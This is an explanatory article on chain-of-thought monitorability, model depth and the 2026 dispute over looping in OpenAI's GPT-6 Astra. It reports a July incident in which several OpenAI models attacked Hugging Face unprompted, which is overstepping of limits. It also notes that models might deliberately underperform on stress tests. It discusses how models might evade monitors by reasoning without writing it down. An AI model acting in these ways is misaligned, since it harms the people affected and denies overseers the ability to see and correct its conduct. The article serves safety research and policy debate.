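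OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so it expects evasion to be possible mostly on tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. Anyone designing tests for scheming would benefit from knowing which tasks these are. They can find out directly by running each task with and without written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. To add to these tests, a depth rating would have to predict which tasks the next model will be able to do without written reasoning, before that model is trained.

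### Choosing questions and certifying models

Even imperfect depth ratings could help people choose test questions. A designer could write pairs of tasks with the same subject, length and stakes but a different number of steps, then use swaps on a sample to check that models take those steps. The ratings would also have to predict failures in models that weren't used to produce the ratings. This use doesn't require evidence about what a model is inclined to do.

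Developers can already calculate an upper limit on the depth a model has available. To certify that the model cannot scheme, they would also need a lower limit on the depth required by every covert strategy that could do serious harm, including strategies nobody has thought of. Complexity theorists rely on unproved conjectures to set such lower limits even for simple problems, such as following a chain of links, and their results don't apply to single tasks. Developers would also have to rule out plans the model learned in training, which may need almost no depth, and show that monitors can understand whatever the model has to write down.

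Even a valid certificate would cover only planning without written reasoning. A model could still write out a harmful plan and carry it out before anyone stepped in. No published evidence comes close to supporting such a certificate, and a low depth figure on its own shouldn't count towards one.

Using depth as a warning about an architecture is more realistic, because a warning doesn't have to be right every time. The most useful evidence would come from training models that differ only in depth and testing whether the deeper ones can do more without writing out their reasoning. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues did something similar with artificial reasoning problems such as addition. A small stack of layers run several times did nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total depth, and much better than the small stack run once, so total depth mattered more on these problems than whether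 the layers were new or repeated. Nobody has published a comparison like this for monitorability in a leading model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, has already given developers advice based on this idea. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that, all else equal, they prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight.

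### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

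Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X. His central claim, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, was that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps which calculations depend on which, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses looping. According to Kahn, he also expected monitoring to become more difficult, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

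The statement rules out a very large increase in depth since GPT-4, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with the model it replaced. If GPT-5.6 Sol had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth, for example, Astra could be three times as deep as Sol and the statement would still be true. The figure also applies only to the current model, and developers could add more loops to the next one.

Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Several safety researchers told Kahn that other companies might copy and extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling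 them to. Investigators relied partly on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The decrease confirmed part of what the critics feared, but not their explanation for it. OpenAI wrote that it was quite confident that architectural changes were not the particular cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control had grown along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, and especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers.

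The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, so looping can't fully explain the growth during that training. Looping could still have made the training more effective, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without loops. OpenAI's statement is also only about control over the chain of thought, which is one part of monitorability.

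Raschka argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. A model with more loops may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model without loops. In 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of his longer article, he points out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody complained that Sol was harder to interpret. He expects stronger models to write less because they make fewer mistakes and have less to correct, and he sees no evidence that looping caused the decline in monitorability.

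Raschka is right that the public evidence doesn't establish looping as the cause, but his comparison doesn't show that the decline is harmless. If stronger models need to write less for any reason, monitors have less text to examine. The jump from Sol to Astra was also much larger than we would expect from the earlier trend in unwritten reasoning.

Subramani doubts that greater intelligence explains such a jump, since something specific must allow the model to look up more facts in sequence. He suspects looping, in which a model runs the same layers again and gets another chance to look up a fact stored in the early ones. This might help with questions like the one about the airport. Saunshi and colleagues found no such advantage over ordinary models of equal depth, but their artificial problems required little or no recall of facts. Subramani's explanation therefore remains possible, though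 untested in Astra. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, but think the evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

### Should developers report depth?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI published monitorability results for Astra, but tests of a finished model come after most of the money has been spent on training, which is too late to influence the choice of architecture.

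Developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. Sheffield and colleagues argue that they should report it, partly because they can calculate it without deciding which tasks to test or how to prompt the model. A company could keep its design secret and report only how many times deeper its model is than a well-known open one, using the same method for both.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies do this for all their general-purpose models near the frontier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The proposal concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but says the public interest is more important.

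The main argument against relying on depth is that it doesn't reflect most of what happens in training, such as a model learning to do several written steps in one pass. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, but its reported depth would have been the same before and after that stage.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and see depth as a complement to tests of behaviour. A measure that depended on the results of training would not be available before training. The danger is that a company could cite a reassuring depth figure while its model becomes more capable without written reasoning. Critics raised a similar concern about Pachocki's reply.

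Redwood Research wants companies to report how well their models perform without a chain of thought, compared with their overall performance. If a new architecture or training method improved performance without a chain of thought much more than overall performance, that would be a warning sign even if depth had not changed. Redwood also proposes stress tests, in which researchers prompt or train a model to pursue a hidden task and check whether monitors detect it. Some training is necessary because a model that is only prompted might deliberately underperform on the test.

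Outsiders still lack the most useful comparison for Astra, which is between its depth and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, both measured relative to the same open model. If OpenAI published this, along with Astra's results at different numbers of loops, other researchers could estimate how much of the new ability came from depth and how much from training.
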